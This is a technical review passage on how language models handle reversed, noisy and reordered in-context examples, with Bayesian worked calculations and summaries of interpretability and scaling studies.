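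Familiar words have their own meanings, which the lookup doesn't use. To measure the effect of these meanings, Gao and Gao wrote twelve-example prompts in several versions that differed only in the label words. One version used words that named the classes, such as "animal" and "food", and another swapped the two words.

Let R be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and P the part that follows the meanings of the words. With the familiar labels in their usual roles, both parts favour the correct answer. When the labels are swapped, they pull in opposite directions:

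margin with usual labels = R + P

margin with swapped labels = R − P

R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. For Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 nats with the usual labels and 0.35 nats with reversed labels, so R is about 2.87 and P is about 2.52. Across the three models, R was between about 2.7 and 2.9 nats, and P between about 2.2 and 2.7. With reversed labels, the two parts nearly cancel, so the models are close to undecided. Qwen3-4B's margin of 0.35 nats corresponds to probabilities of 59% for the label that follows the examples and 41% for the other. With the usual labels, it favoured the correct answer by more than 200 to 1.

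Any two numbers can be split this way, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that two processes are at work. Gao and Gao provide better evidence with an experiment that removed most of the parts of the network that process one position at a time. The resulting drop was 3.8 nats when the labels were familiar words but only 1.1 when they were invented, so much of the effect of word meaning seems to come from outside the lookup.

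They repeated the measurements on four sizes of the Qwen3 base model, again with twelve examples per prompt. The table gives the results in nats.

| Model size (weights) | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Usual labels | Swapped labels | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
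| 8 billion | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both parts grow with size, but R grows faster. The margin for swapped labels therefore rises from zero to 1.05 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 74% for the label that follows the examples. R is also larger than the margin for "foo" and "bar" at every size, so the models follow demonstrations more strongly when the labels are real words. Gao and Gao found that many additional heads help copy a word like "animal" but contribute little to copying an invented one.

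All four sizes had readers and brakes, so the larger models didn't need a new component to follow a reversed code. The clearest change was in the heads that suppress the meanings of the label words, whose combined effect rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. The margin for swapped labels rose with it, but this is a correlation across only four models and could have other causes.

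Instruction tuning made both pulls stronger but left them close in size. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, R was 7.30 nats and P, the pull of word meaning, was 6.75. If P were 10% stronger, it would exceed R on average. These results cover two classes, short sentences and models of up to 8 billion weights, so they explain how a near-tie can arise but can't predict what a much larger assistant would do.

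### How often models follow a reversed code

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) compared models of several sizes, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models ignored reversed labels and answered according to the labels' ordinary meanings, while large models could follow the examples. Larger models were also better at learning labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning made models better at learning new labels, but it increased their reliance on word meaning even more, which fits the loss of steerability that Sorensen and colleagues later measured.

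Following the examples may also hurt performance when only some of the labels are wrong. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?*, found that larger models were more easily distracted by noise. Models that can follow reversed labels may also not do so reliably. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, even with the largest number of examples tested for each task.

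Krishna Kumar tested eight newer models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, on eight classification tasks. The paper's headline result is that the models overrode the meanings of the labels 0% of the time. The paper's definition guarantees this result, because an answer counted as an override only if it matched both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 93.7% of film reviews correctly in one collection and 92.5% in another when given eight normal examples. With eight reversed examples, it followed the reversed code for 51.6% and 52.6% of the reviews, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the task had three labels and the code rotated them, the model mostly kept to the ordinary meanings. In two tests of whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, it followed the new code for 27.0% and 23.8%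 of the pairs and gave the ordinary label for 58.9% and 53.9%.

The near-even split on film reviews resembles the near-tie that Gao and Gao found, but it may have a different cause. Each of Krishna Kumar's prompts began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of a review as POS or NEG. The reversed examples contradicted this instruction, so a model that kept to the labels' ordinary meanings was arguably following the instruction.

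Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested seven models of about one billion weights, some of which wholly or partly replace attention with another design. They consistently replaced each correct answer with one of the wrong options and gave up to 32 examples. Every model did better with the examples than without them, and the attention-based models gained the most as the number of examples grew. However, a model that relies on the labels' ordinary meanings starts with a very low score on this test, and its score can rise a great deal if its answers merely move closer to chance. A gain therefore shows that the examples have some influence, but not that the model follows the new labels.

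The number of examples may matter as much as the size of the model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 examples and treated each one as evidence for a new rule. One of their tasks was to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the three labels rotated. According to their account, the probability p that a model follows the new code after N examples satisfies

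ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + γN^(1 − α)

The constant b is the prior in nats and is negative if the model initially favours the ordinary meanings. The constant γ measures how persuasive the examples are, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The right-hand side is then −4 plus the square root of N. The model would follow the new code with a probability of 12% after four examples, 50% after 16 and 98% after 64. The curve is S-shaped, so a model can seem to ignore a reversed code for a long time and then adopt it fairly quickly. On this view, a test with four or eight examples may only show that the model needs more examples.

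The equation's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.96 on the financial sentences. This figure also covers runs in which Bigelow and colleagues directly altered the model's internal state, which the full equation represents with an extra term. They fitted the constants to averages over 100 sets of examples, so the equation describes typical behaviour better than behaviour on any single prompt. The model needed substantially more examples to adopt the rotated labels than to adopt a persona, such as a narcissist, from sample answers. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, adopted personas after a few examples, but the paper doesn't report whether it adopted rotated labels as quickly.

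Users can fine-tune a model when examples alone are unreliable. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a navigation task and found that examples alone worked badly and fine-tuning did significantly better. A related method, symbol tuning, trains models on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols.

### Stating the code outright

A user can also state the new meaning explicitly, which removes any doubt about whether the reversal is intended, but familiar meanings still interfere. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used prompts that defined "doctor" as "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor". Control prompts replaced "doctor" with a word that had no strong associations. The small model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct preferred "forest" to "hospital" by 16.6 nats in the control prompts and by 8.0 nats when the prompt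 redefined "doctor". It would have answered "forest" either way, so an accuracy test would have missed the interference.

Across 11 models with up to 9 billion weights, the familiar meaning reduced the margin by between 1.31 and 2.71 nats on average. Redefining a word as its opposite, such as "small" as "big", reduced it by 1.16 nats, less than any other kind of redefinition. That is surprising if opposites are the hardest to override, but Wang phrased the question differently for opposites, so the wording may explain the difference. The instruction-tuned models showed less interference than the base models, after allowing for differences such as size. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning strengthened the reliance on word meaning, but their prompts conveyed the new code through examples. Instruction tuning may make a model better at following a stated definition without making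 it better at inferring one.

Larger models are much better at following an explicit instruction to reverse labels. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told five sizes of Qwen3.5 to work out the sentiment of a text and return the opposite. They gave no examples and turned off the models' ability to reason before answering. They counted only texts that a model had classified correctly under a normal instruction, so that errors in classification wouldn't be confused with failures to follow the reversal. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, still gave the true sentiment for 94–98% of these texts, depending on the collection, compared with only 2–9% for the largest, with 27 billion.

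Between these extremes, the wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. On average across three wordings, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the reversal for 57% of the financial sentences, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. It must have obeyed at least one wording most of the time and largely ignored another, although all three asked for the same thing. A single prompt would therefore be a poor test of a model of this size.

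There is also some evidence that larger recent models can use examples to overcome a strong prior. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports tests in which two models, with 31 and 32 billion weights, counted things in pictures that sometimes contradicted general knowledge. Without examples, the models often gave the correct count almost no probability. Sixteen examples improved their answers substantially. Letting the models reason before answering didn't consistently help them learn from examples. But the right answer was visible in the picture and no label had changed its meaning, so the task was easier to interpret than one with reversed labels.

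None of these studies tested reversed labels on the largest assistants of 2026. The trend with size and the 27-billion model's ability to follow an explicit reversal both suggest that such assistants can follow a reversed code. Whether they do so after four unexplained examples also depends on how they interpret the user's purpose. A researcher could separate ability from interpretation by giving the same assistant the reversed examples with and without a sentence that explains the code. If it follows the code only when the sentence is present, it has the ability but doesn't take the examples as an instruction.

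## Wrong labels: error or instruction

A user who labels a single review complaining about cold soup "positive" has probably made a mistake, but if every complaint in the prompt has that label, the user may have deliberately given it a different meaning. It is harder to judge whether the model should follow the labels when only some of them depart from their usual meaning.

### Random, occasional and patterned errors

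Suppose someone labels restaurant reviews by tossing a coin, writing "positive" for heads and "negative" for tails. About half of the labels will be right by chance, but they contain no information about which label the next review should get. A good reader learns from them only that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and otherwise answers as if there were no examples.

Occasional errors come from a labeller who knows the rule but sometimes misapplies it. The other labels still show the rule, so the reader should discount the one that doesn't fit.

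Apparent errors sometimes follow a pattern. A user might label "Great noodles, but the waiter insulted us and we left" as positive, and "Lovely staff, we'll be back, though the fish was dry" as negative. Each label looks like a mistake by itself, but together they suggest that the user is rating only the food. A model that discounted both would lose the best evidence of what the user wants.

Sometimes, though, a pattern in the examples is an error rather than an instruction. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) describes a test in which the question asked GPT-4 to join the last letters of several words, but the worked examples used the first letters. Following the examples therefore meant disobeying the user. With four such examples, GPT-4 got only 52.27% of the four-word problems right, and it tended to make the same error as the examples. It could correct the error if it first rephrased the question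 in its own words.

### Weighing odd labels against a prior

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a label should change a reader's mind. The reader starts with prior odds between two rules and multiplies them by how much better one rule predicts the labels than the other. Suppose the only candidates are the usual rule and the reversed rule, and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. If r labels fit the reversed rule and u labels fit the usual one, then

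odds of reversed to usual = prior odds × ((1 − e) / e)^(r − u)

If the usual rule has a prior of 0.99, the reversed rule has a prior of 0.01, and the label error rate e is 0.1, then each reversed example is nine times as likely under the reversed rule as under the usual one (0.9 against 0.1). The prior odds of the reversed rule are 1 to 99. After one reversed example and no others, they are 9 to 99, a probability of 8%. A second reversed example raises the probability to 45%, and a third to 88%.

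The result depends heavily on the labeller's error rate. The table shows the probability of the reversed rule for three error rates, with the same prior.

| Chance that a label is wrong | One reversed example | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 30% | 2% | 5% | 11% |

Three examples that a developer wrote by hand and checked are closer to the first row, and examples from a spreadsheet that many people filled in hurriedly are closer to the last. The same odd label can therefore be good evidence of an instruction in one prompt and almost no evidence in another.

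Labels that follow the usual rule are evidence against the reversed rule. In the restaurant prompt with one wrong label, three examples support the usual rule and one supports the reversed rule. With a 10% error rate, the odds are about 8,000 to 1 for the usual rule, so the reader should treat the soup label as a mistake.

That kind of certainty can arise even when two rules start out equally likely. If seven examples support one rule and one supports the other, the opposing pair cancels out and leaves six. Each of the six multiplies the odds by 9, so the odds in favour of the majority rule are 9⁶, or about 531,000 to 1.

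No fixed policy is right, because a model that always ignored unusual labels would misread the user who consistently reversed three labels, and a model that always followed them would misread the user who mislabelled one example in eight by mistake.

An assistant also has a different job from a text predictor. Suppose a model is certain of the rule and the labeller errs 10% of the time. A perfect predictor of the labeller's next answer would give the wrong label a probability of 10%. An assistant should infer that error rate but not imitate it, because the user wants the label that the rule requires. If the model always outputs the most probable label, predicting the labeller and following the rule lead to the same answer here.

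### What two rules leave out

The calculation assumes that the reader knows the error rate. Suppose the labels on 16 examples are random, but the reader still assumes a 10% error rate. By chance, at least ten of the 16 labels will fit the reversed rule in about 23% of such prompts, and the formula will then give the reversed rule a probability of at least 98%. A better reader would notice that a ten-to-six split is unlikely at a 10% error rate. Six or more errors among 16 labels would occur about 0.3% of the time, so the labels are probably much less reliable than the reader assumed.

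If the error rate is unknown, the reader should be less certain of the rule, but the same rule remains the more likely one. If every rate from 0 to 50% is equally likely beforehand, seven examples against one favour the majority's rule by about 50 to 1 instead of 531,000 to 1.

Errors may not be independent either. Someone who misunderstood the task will mislabel many reviews in the same way, and ten of those labels are little better evidence than one. In the formula above, every example multiplies the odds by the same amount, but the curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to language models gives each further example less weight than the one before. This would be sensible for a reader who suspects that the examples share a source of error.

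Real prompts also allow far more than two rules, such as "rate only the food" or a rule that changes partway through the prompt. A sufficiently complicated rule can fit any set of labels perfectly, for instance "use the usual labels, except for soup". A reader who considered such rules without penalising them would never find an error. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) proposes such a penalty in a model of how language models learn from examples. More complex rules have lower priors and need more examples. With the illustrative constants used earlier for the curve of Bigelow and colleagues, a rule with a prior of −4 nats reaches even odds after 16 examples, while a more complex rule with a prior of −6 nats needs 36.

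The right response also depends on what the system can output. If there is a 45% chance that the wrong labels are an instruction, a classifier that can output only one word should still use the ordinary label, but an assistant in a conversation can ask what the user meant.

### The dispute over random labels

Min and colleagues made label noise a prominent topic in 2022 when they found that random labels did little harm. They tested six models on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt, and used two methods to get answers from each model. Random labels lowered performance by an average of 2.6 percentage points in classification tasks and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

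Other edits did more damage. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups where Min and colleagues tried it. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that the model can already match reviews to sentiments, and that examples help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to format the answer.

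For a familiar task, random labels would also have little effect on a good Bayesian reader, since they mostly cancel out and leave it relying on its prior. More surprisingly, three of the four combinations of model and task that Min and colleagues examined kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples when every label was wrong. In a task with two classes, making every label wrong swaps the two labels consistently, and 16 examples of that swap should outweigh almost any prior. These models seem to have made very little use of how inputs were paired with labels.

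Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. On a hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, differed by as much as 80 percentage points between correct and entirely wrong labels. They measured sensitivity by fitting a straight line,

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

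where the slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels that become wrong. Over 17 datasets, the average slope was 0.309 in their set-up. Individual slopes ran from slightly below zero to 0.815, for the hate-speech dataset.

Corrupting labels in lopsided datasets also changes how often each label appears, which could explain part of the effect. Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on these datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt, and the average slopes were still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for another. They also found that where the slope was below 0.1, the models could hardly do the task even with correct labels, so insensitivity can be a sign of failure. More detailed task descriptions reduced sensitivity without reducing accuracy, as one would expect if a description strengthens the prior.

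Results from newer models support the reply. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on their seven small models, accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct labels. Adding examples helped most of the models when 75% of the labels were correct, and hurt when 25% or none were.

### One wrong example among several right ones

A familiar task is a poor test of how a model weighs conflicting examples, because the model can answer from its training instead. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) avoids this problem by using two tasks that a model can't do reliably without examples.

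In the first task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. A prompt might contain 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8 and 9 ? 4 = 13, which all fit addition, along with 7 ? 2 = 5, which fits subtraction. The model then has to work out 6 ? 3. In the second task, invented words stand for colours and objects. Three examples might use "zandolex" for purple and a fourth might use it for blue. The model then has to give the colour in a new phrase.

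Jiao and colleagues tested four models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, using four, six or eight examples. Without examples, the models solved at most 42% of the arithmetic problems and 8% of the word problems. With correct examples, they solved between 69% and 100%, depending on the model and task. The researchers then corrupted one example at a time, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

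A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. The largest drop was 58 points, on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight examples were correct. The drop also varied with the position of the corrupted example, although all the examples were equally informative.

Jiao and colleagues looked at the arithmetic problems that a model answered correctly with clean examples but wrongly with corrupted ones. In Qwen3-4B, 81% of these wrong answers came from applying the corrupted operator to the query, as did 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. A model choosing at random between the two wrong operators would have picked the corrupted one about half the time, so confusion alone doesn't explain the errors.

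These are clear failures by the Bayesian standard. Nothing in the tasks favours one operator or colour in advance. With seven examples against one, the odds favour the majority answer by about 531,000 to 1, or 50 to 1 if the reader knows nothing about the error rate. Jiao and colleagues also had the models choose the most probable token at each step, so an ideal reader would have lost no accuracy to random sampling. The models received no warning about errors, but even if they took the question mark to stand for a different operator in each line, the best guess for the query would still be the most common operator.

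The failure also occurred when models could reason before answering. All the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the two Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning first.

### How the wrong rule gets through

Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each operator in a model's internal state, to find out where the wrong rule enters. With one corrupted example, the classifiers could detect both operators from the early and middle layers onwards. A preference for an answer appeared only in the last layers.

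At the end of this process, when three examples supported the correct operator and one supported the corrupted one, one model gave them average probabilities of 0.393 and 0.221. That is a ratio of 1.8 to 1, whereas the Bayesian odds would be 81 to 1 with a 10% error rate. The ratio is only a rough guide, because averages over many prompts can hide some very confident answers, but the single corrupted example clearly had far more influence than it should have.

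Jiao and colleagues trace the problem to two sets of attention heads. What they call vulnerability heads occur mostly in the early and middle layers. Such a head pays unusually close attention to the example in a certain position, and its output changes a great deal when that example is corrupted. Its score is the product of the two quantities:

vulnerability = (attention to the example) × (relative change in the head's output)

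Susceptible heads are concentrated in the late layers, where the model's answer is determined. With clean examples, such a head may push towards the correct rule. Its susceptibility score measures how much that push weakens, relative to any push towards the wrong rule, when one example is corrupted.

The scores show only a correlation, so Jiao and colleagues switched off 5, 8 or 10 of the highest-scoring heads and remeasured accuracy on corrupted arithmetic prompts. For vulnerability heads, the largest improvement was 11.1%, from switching off eight in Llama-3.2-3B. For susceptible heads, it was 10.3%, from switching off five in Qwen3-0.6B. Switching off random heads made every model worse, which suggests that the chosen heads contribute to the errors.

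These gains are relative, so an 11% improvement would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. They also varied with the model and the number of heads switched off. In Qwen3-4B, the model with the 81% figure, switching off heads never improved accuracy by more than 2%. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off five vulnerability heads did not help, but switching off eight gave the best result in the study. The heads are evidently part of the mechanism, but most of the damage must have other causes or be spread over many more components.

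The susceptible heads may be more general than the vulnerability heads. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared ten of their top 20 susceptible heads and four of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Switching off the susceptible heads found with the invented words also improved accuracy on corrupted arithmetic, by 3.8% on average across the models.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were more easily distracted by noise. Later tests on larger models have had mixed results.

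In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to infer a rule from ten examples and write it as a short program. They told the models that some examples might be wrong. A problem counted as solved only if the program gave the right output for all ten new inputs. One task used the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, and another used functions that transform lists of numbers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the models wrote the program without reasoning first.

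| Model and task | No wrong examples | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lists | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, lists | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o, Caesar cipher | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Caesar cipher | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |

One wrong example in ten did little harm on the lists. On the cipher, it halved DeepSeek-V3's score and, oddly, raised GPT-4o's.

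DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better overall, but wrong examples still affected it. Its score on the lists fell from 76.0% to 68.4% when one example in ten was wrong. On a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, it solved 65 of 100 problems with or without the wrong example, but they weren't the same 65. With the wrong example, it failed 15 problems it had solved before and solved 15 it had failed. Some of these changes would probably have happened on a second run with the same examples.

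Li and colleagues also tested errors that follow a familiar rule, using addition in an unusual number base with ordinary decimal sums as the wrong examples. In base 8, for instance, 27 + 35 is 64, and the wrong example would give 62. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 lost between 6 and 14 points on these tasks when one example in ten was wrong. It lost between 4 and 8.5 points on the ciphers and lists, where the errors were random replacements. The tasks differ in other ways, but a wrong example that agrees with a strong prior should be especially likely to mislead a model.

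Models seem to tolerate wrong examples better when they are given many more examples overall. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, between 64 and 1,024 examples of an unknown function. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight examples were wrong, and remained decent even when three in four were.

If there were only two possible labels and three in four were wrong, following the majority would lead to wrong answers. Most of these functions have many possible outputs, which makes the problem easier. If the wrong outputs follow no common rule, the 16 correct examples among 64 are still the largest group that a single simple rule can explain.

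Yan and colleagues warned the models in some prompts that a few examples were wrong, and in others told them exactly how many, but generally saw no significant change. In an older study, *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), a warning reduced the harm from one, two or four wrong examples in eight, but a significant loss remained.

Both 2025 studies used models that are now far behind the best. They also tested something harder than weighing two rules, since a model has to come up with the right function before it can count the examples that support it. A current assistant might easily handle the small tasks of Jiao and colleagues, but none of these experiments included one.

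### Making models less sensitive to wrong examples

If models weigh evidence badly, a program can do the weighing for them. Li and colleagues had a model propose several rules, one from the full set of examples and the others from random subsets, which might contain no errors. A program then ran each rule on all the examples and kept the one that fitted the most. The model saw some of the examples that this rule got wrong and tried to improve it. With equal priors and independent errors, the rule that fits the most examples is also the most probable one under the Bayesian calculation. When one example in ten was wrong, DeepSeek-V3 scored 64.8% on the lists with this method and 52.0% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The method works only for rules that a computer can run, which excludes most of what users want from an assistant.

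Other methods change how the model processes the examples. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) describes one that adjusts the model's stored representation of the examples before the model answers. This method was more accurate than ordinary in-context learning on two sets of tasks when up to 75% of the labels were wrong.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, changed a single number, the temperature τ. A model divides its attention scores by τ before converting them into weights, so a higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. They analysed a simplified model that predicts a number from noisy numerical examples, and found that its expected squared error has the form

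error = a/τ² − b/τ + c

which is smallest when τ = 2a/b. Noisier labels increase a and leave b unchanged, so the best temperature rises with the noise and the examples have less influence on the prediction. An ideal Bayesian estimate behaves similarly, moving towards the prior as the labels become less reliable. Demir and Doğan also report gains with noisy examples on two real but old language models, GPT-2 and Llama2-7B.

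A model can reproduce a wrong label without repeating the error on new inputs. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) trained a very simple classifier on artificial data and flipped each example's label with a fixed probability, as in the Bayesian calculation above. In some conditions, the classifier reproduced the examples' wrong labels and still classified new inputs correctly, which is called benign overfitting. In the restaurant prompt, a model that did this would label the cold soup "positive" if asked about it again, but would label every new complaint "negative".

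Developers can also try to remove wrong examples before a model sees them, but Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that correct examples can lower accuracy too. They altered the inputs of demonstrations in sentiment, logic and mathematics tasks and gave each altered input its correct answer. The drop could be substantial, especially with smaller models, harder tasks and a larger share of altered examples.

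## Whether the order of examples should matter

Reordering the restaurant reviews doesn't change their labels, but requiring the same answer also assumes that an example's position carries no information. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It holds for many prompts but fails for others that look very similar.

### What exchangeability means

Examples are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable. If z₁ to zₙ stand for the examples, each with its label, and z′₁ to z′ₙ for the same examples in another order, then

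P(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = P(z′₁, z′₂, …, z′ₙ)

for every possible reordering. The examples don't have to be independent. If one complaint has the label "foo", the next complaint probably has it too, whichever of the two comes first.

A Bayesian reader who makes this assumption reaches the same answer in any order. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible rule θ is proportional to its prior times one factor for each example:

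P(θ | z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

Changing the order of the factors doesn't change a product, so the earlier calculation for wrong labels needed only the number of labels on each side.

The reverse also holds, by a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti that Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) discuss in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Under mild conditions, a reader who treats an endless series of examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order never matters, must reason as if one fixed but unknown rule had produced each of them independently. According to *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), order may carry information when the source of the examples drifts during the prompt, or when someone chooses each example in response to the earlier ones.

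### A rule that can switch

Suppose a user labels reviews "foo" or "bar". Rule A uses "foo" for complaints and "bar" for praise, and rule B swaps them. The two rules are equally likely at the start, and each example fits the current rule with probability 0.9. The rule switches with probability 0.1 before each new item, including the query.

If p is the probability of rule A after one example, the probability that A governs the next item is

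p′ = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The next example then multiplies the odds of A by 9 if it fits A, or divides them by 9 if it fits B. After two examples that fit A and two that fit B, in that order, the successive probabilities of A are 0.90, 0.98, 0.45 and 0.09. The possible switch before the query raises the last figure to 0.17. If the two B examples come first, the final probability of A is 0.83.

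The table gives the probability that rule A governs the query, for three chances of a switch.

| Order of the examples | No switching | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| B, B, A, A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| B, A, A, A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The first two rows contain the same examples, but a reader who thinks the rule may have changed should answer them differently. Even a 1% chance of a change clearly affects the answer when the evidence is evenly balanced.

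Giving more weight to recent examples is sometimes correct. It becomes recency bias when a model favours the last label or rule more than the chance that the rule has changed can justify. Favouring the last label word is especially hard to defend. If the last example is a favourable review marked "bar", it supports rule A, under which favourable reviews get "bar" and complaints get "foo". A model that answers "bar" to everything after that example is repeating the label without applying the rule.

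### Four hard cases

Order should matter when the prompt suggests change, correction or sequence. Four cases show where that leads.

A restaurant manager gives an assistant a year of complaints, each with a date and whether the restaurant offered a refund or a voucher. The decisions seem to shift from refunds to vouchers in June. The most recent records should count most, and the dates show which those are. Shuffling the lines should therefore leave the assistant's answer unchanged, while swapping the dates between records may change it. A model that relies on the position of the lines and overlooks the dates will fail both tests.

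The second user gives three examples, then writes "actually, do it like this" above a fourth that breaks the pattern. Without those words, a reader who allows a 10% chance of a switch would be almost undecided, as the fourth row of the table shows. The words make it clear that the user wants the last example followed. If a researcher moves the words and their example to the top, there is no earlier example to correct. The reordered prompt is a different request, so invariance doesn't apply. The case is harder when the user adds the fourth example without comment.

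In the third case, a teacher puts easy problems before hard ones. The order helps the learner to follow but isn't evidence about which rule is right, so a perfect reader would learn the same from any order, though a limited reader may not. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested prompts that contained examples of two simple tasks and of the two combined. The accuracy of two older 7-billion-parameter models differed drastically depending on whether the combined examples came first, in the middle or last. A model that does worse when the lesson is out of order has shown a limit on what it can learn rather than misread the user's intent.

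The fourth user pastes in rows from a spreadsheet and mentions that they are in random order, so the rows are exchangeable. Even if the person labelling them changed the rule halfway through, nobody can tell which rows were labelled later. With two examples for each rule, the probability of A should therefore be 0.50 in every order. Any effect of order is an error, which makes a shuffled spreadsheet the cleanest test for recency bias. Asking the model whether row order matters would be a much weaker test. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of language models applied to structured data, points out that a model can describe a property of the data while its computation violates it.

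Models can learn to rely more on order in tasks where it matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then shuffled each person's earlier choices 50 times per prediction. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the sets of objects were unrelated. Shuffling barely affected the predictions. In another, people chose between sums of money at different times, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling changed these predictions, as it should. The models therefore use the order, though this result doesn't show whether they use it well.

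### How far order moves real models

In 2021, Lu and colleagues put four film reviews into all 24 possible orders and gave each version to several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy, close to that of models trained on tens of thousands of reviews, while others gave about 50%, the same as guessing. Adding more examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders.

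Whether an order worked well depended on the model. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. When Lu and colleagues ranked the orders by accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3, the rankings had a correlation of 0.05, so an order's accuracy with one model didn't predict its accuracy with the other. Nor did the accuracy of a label pattern, such as two negatives followed by two positives, with one model predict its accuracy with another. A recency bias common to all the models should have made the same patterns bad for every model, so it can't be the whole explanation. The bad orders were alike in that the model gave most queries the same label.

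The task mattered as well as the model's size. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, but 71.2% on classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

Newer models vary much less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of replacing them in *Order Matters*. They tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5. For each task they drew ten sets of examples, put each set into ten orders and measured accuracy on 500 questions. Changing the order affected accuracy nearly as much as changing the examples, with an average standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points across orders and 2.25 across sets.

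The comparison understates the effect of order, because a new set of examples is also a new arrangement, so the 2.25 points include some of that effect. The choice of examples had 9% more effect than their order in classification, and 46% more in tasks where the model wrote out an answer. For GPT-5 nano, order had the larger effect, at 2.34 points compared with 1.98 for choice. Two points on 500 questions is a net change of ten answers, and the flip rate could be much higher.

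Whether adding examples reduces the effect of their order depends on the kind of task. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 examples in five random orders. As they added examples, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders shrank in classification but grew in reasoning tasks, where each example included a worked solution. This happened with both Qwen2.5-14B, which answers directly, and Qwen3-14B, which reasons first.

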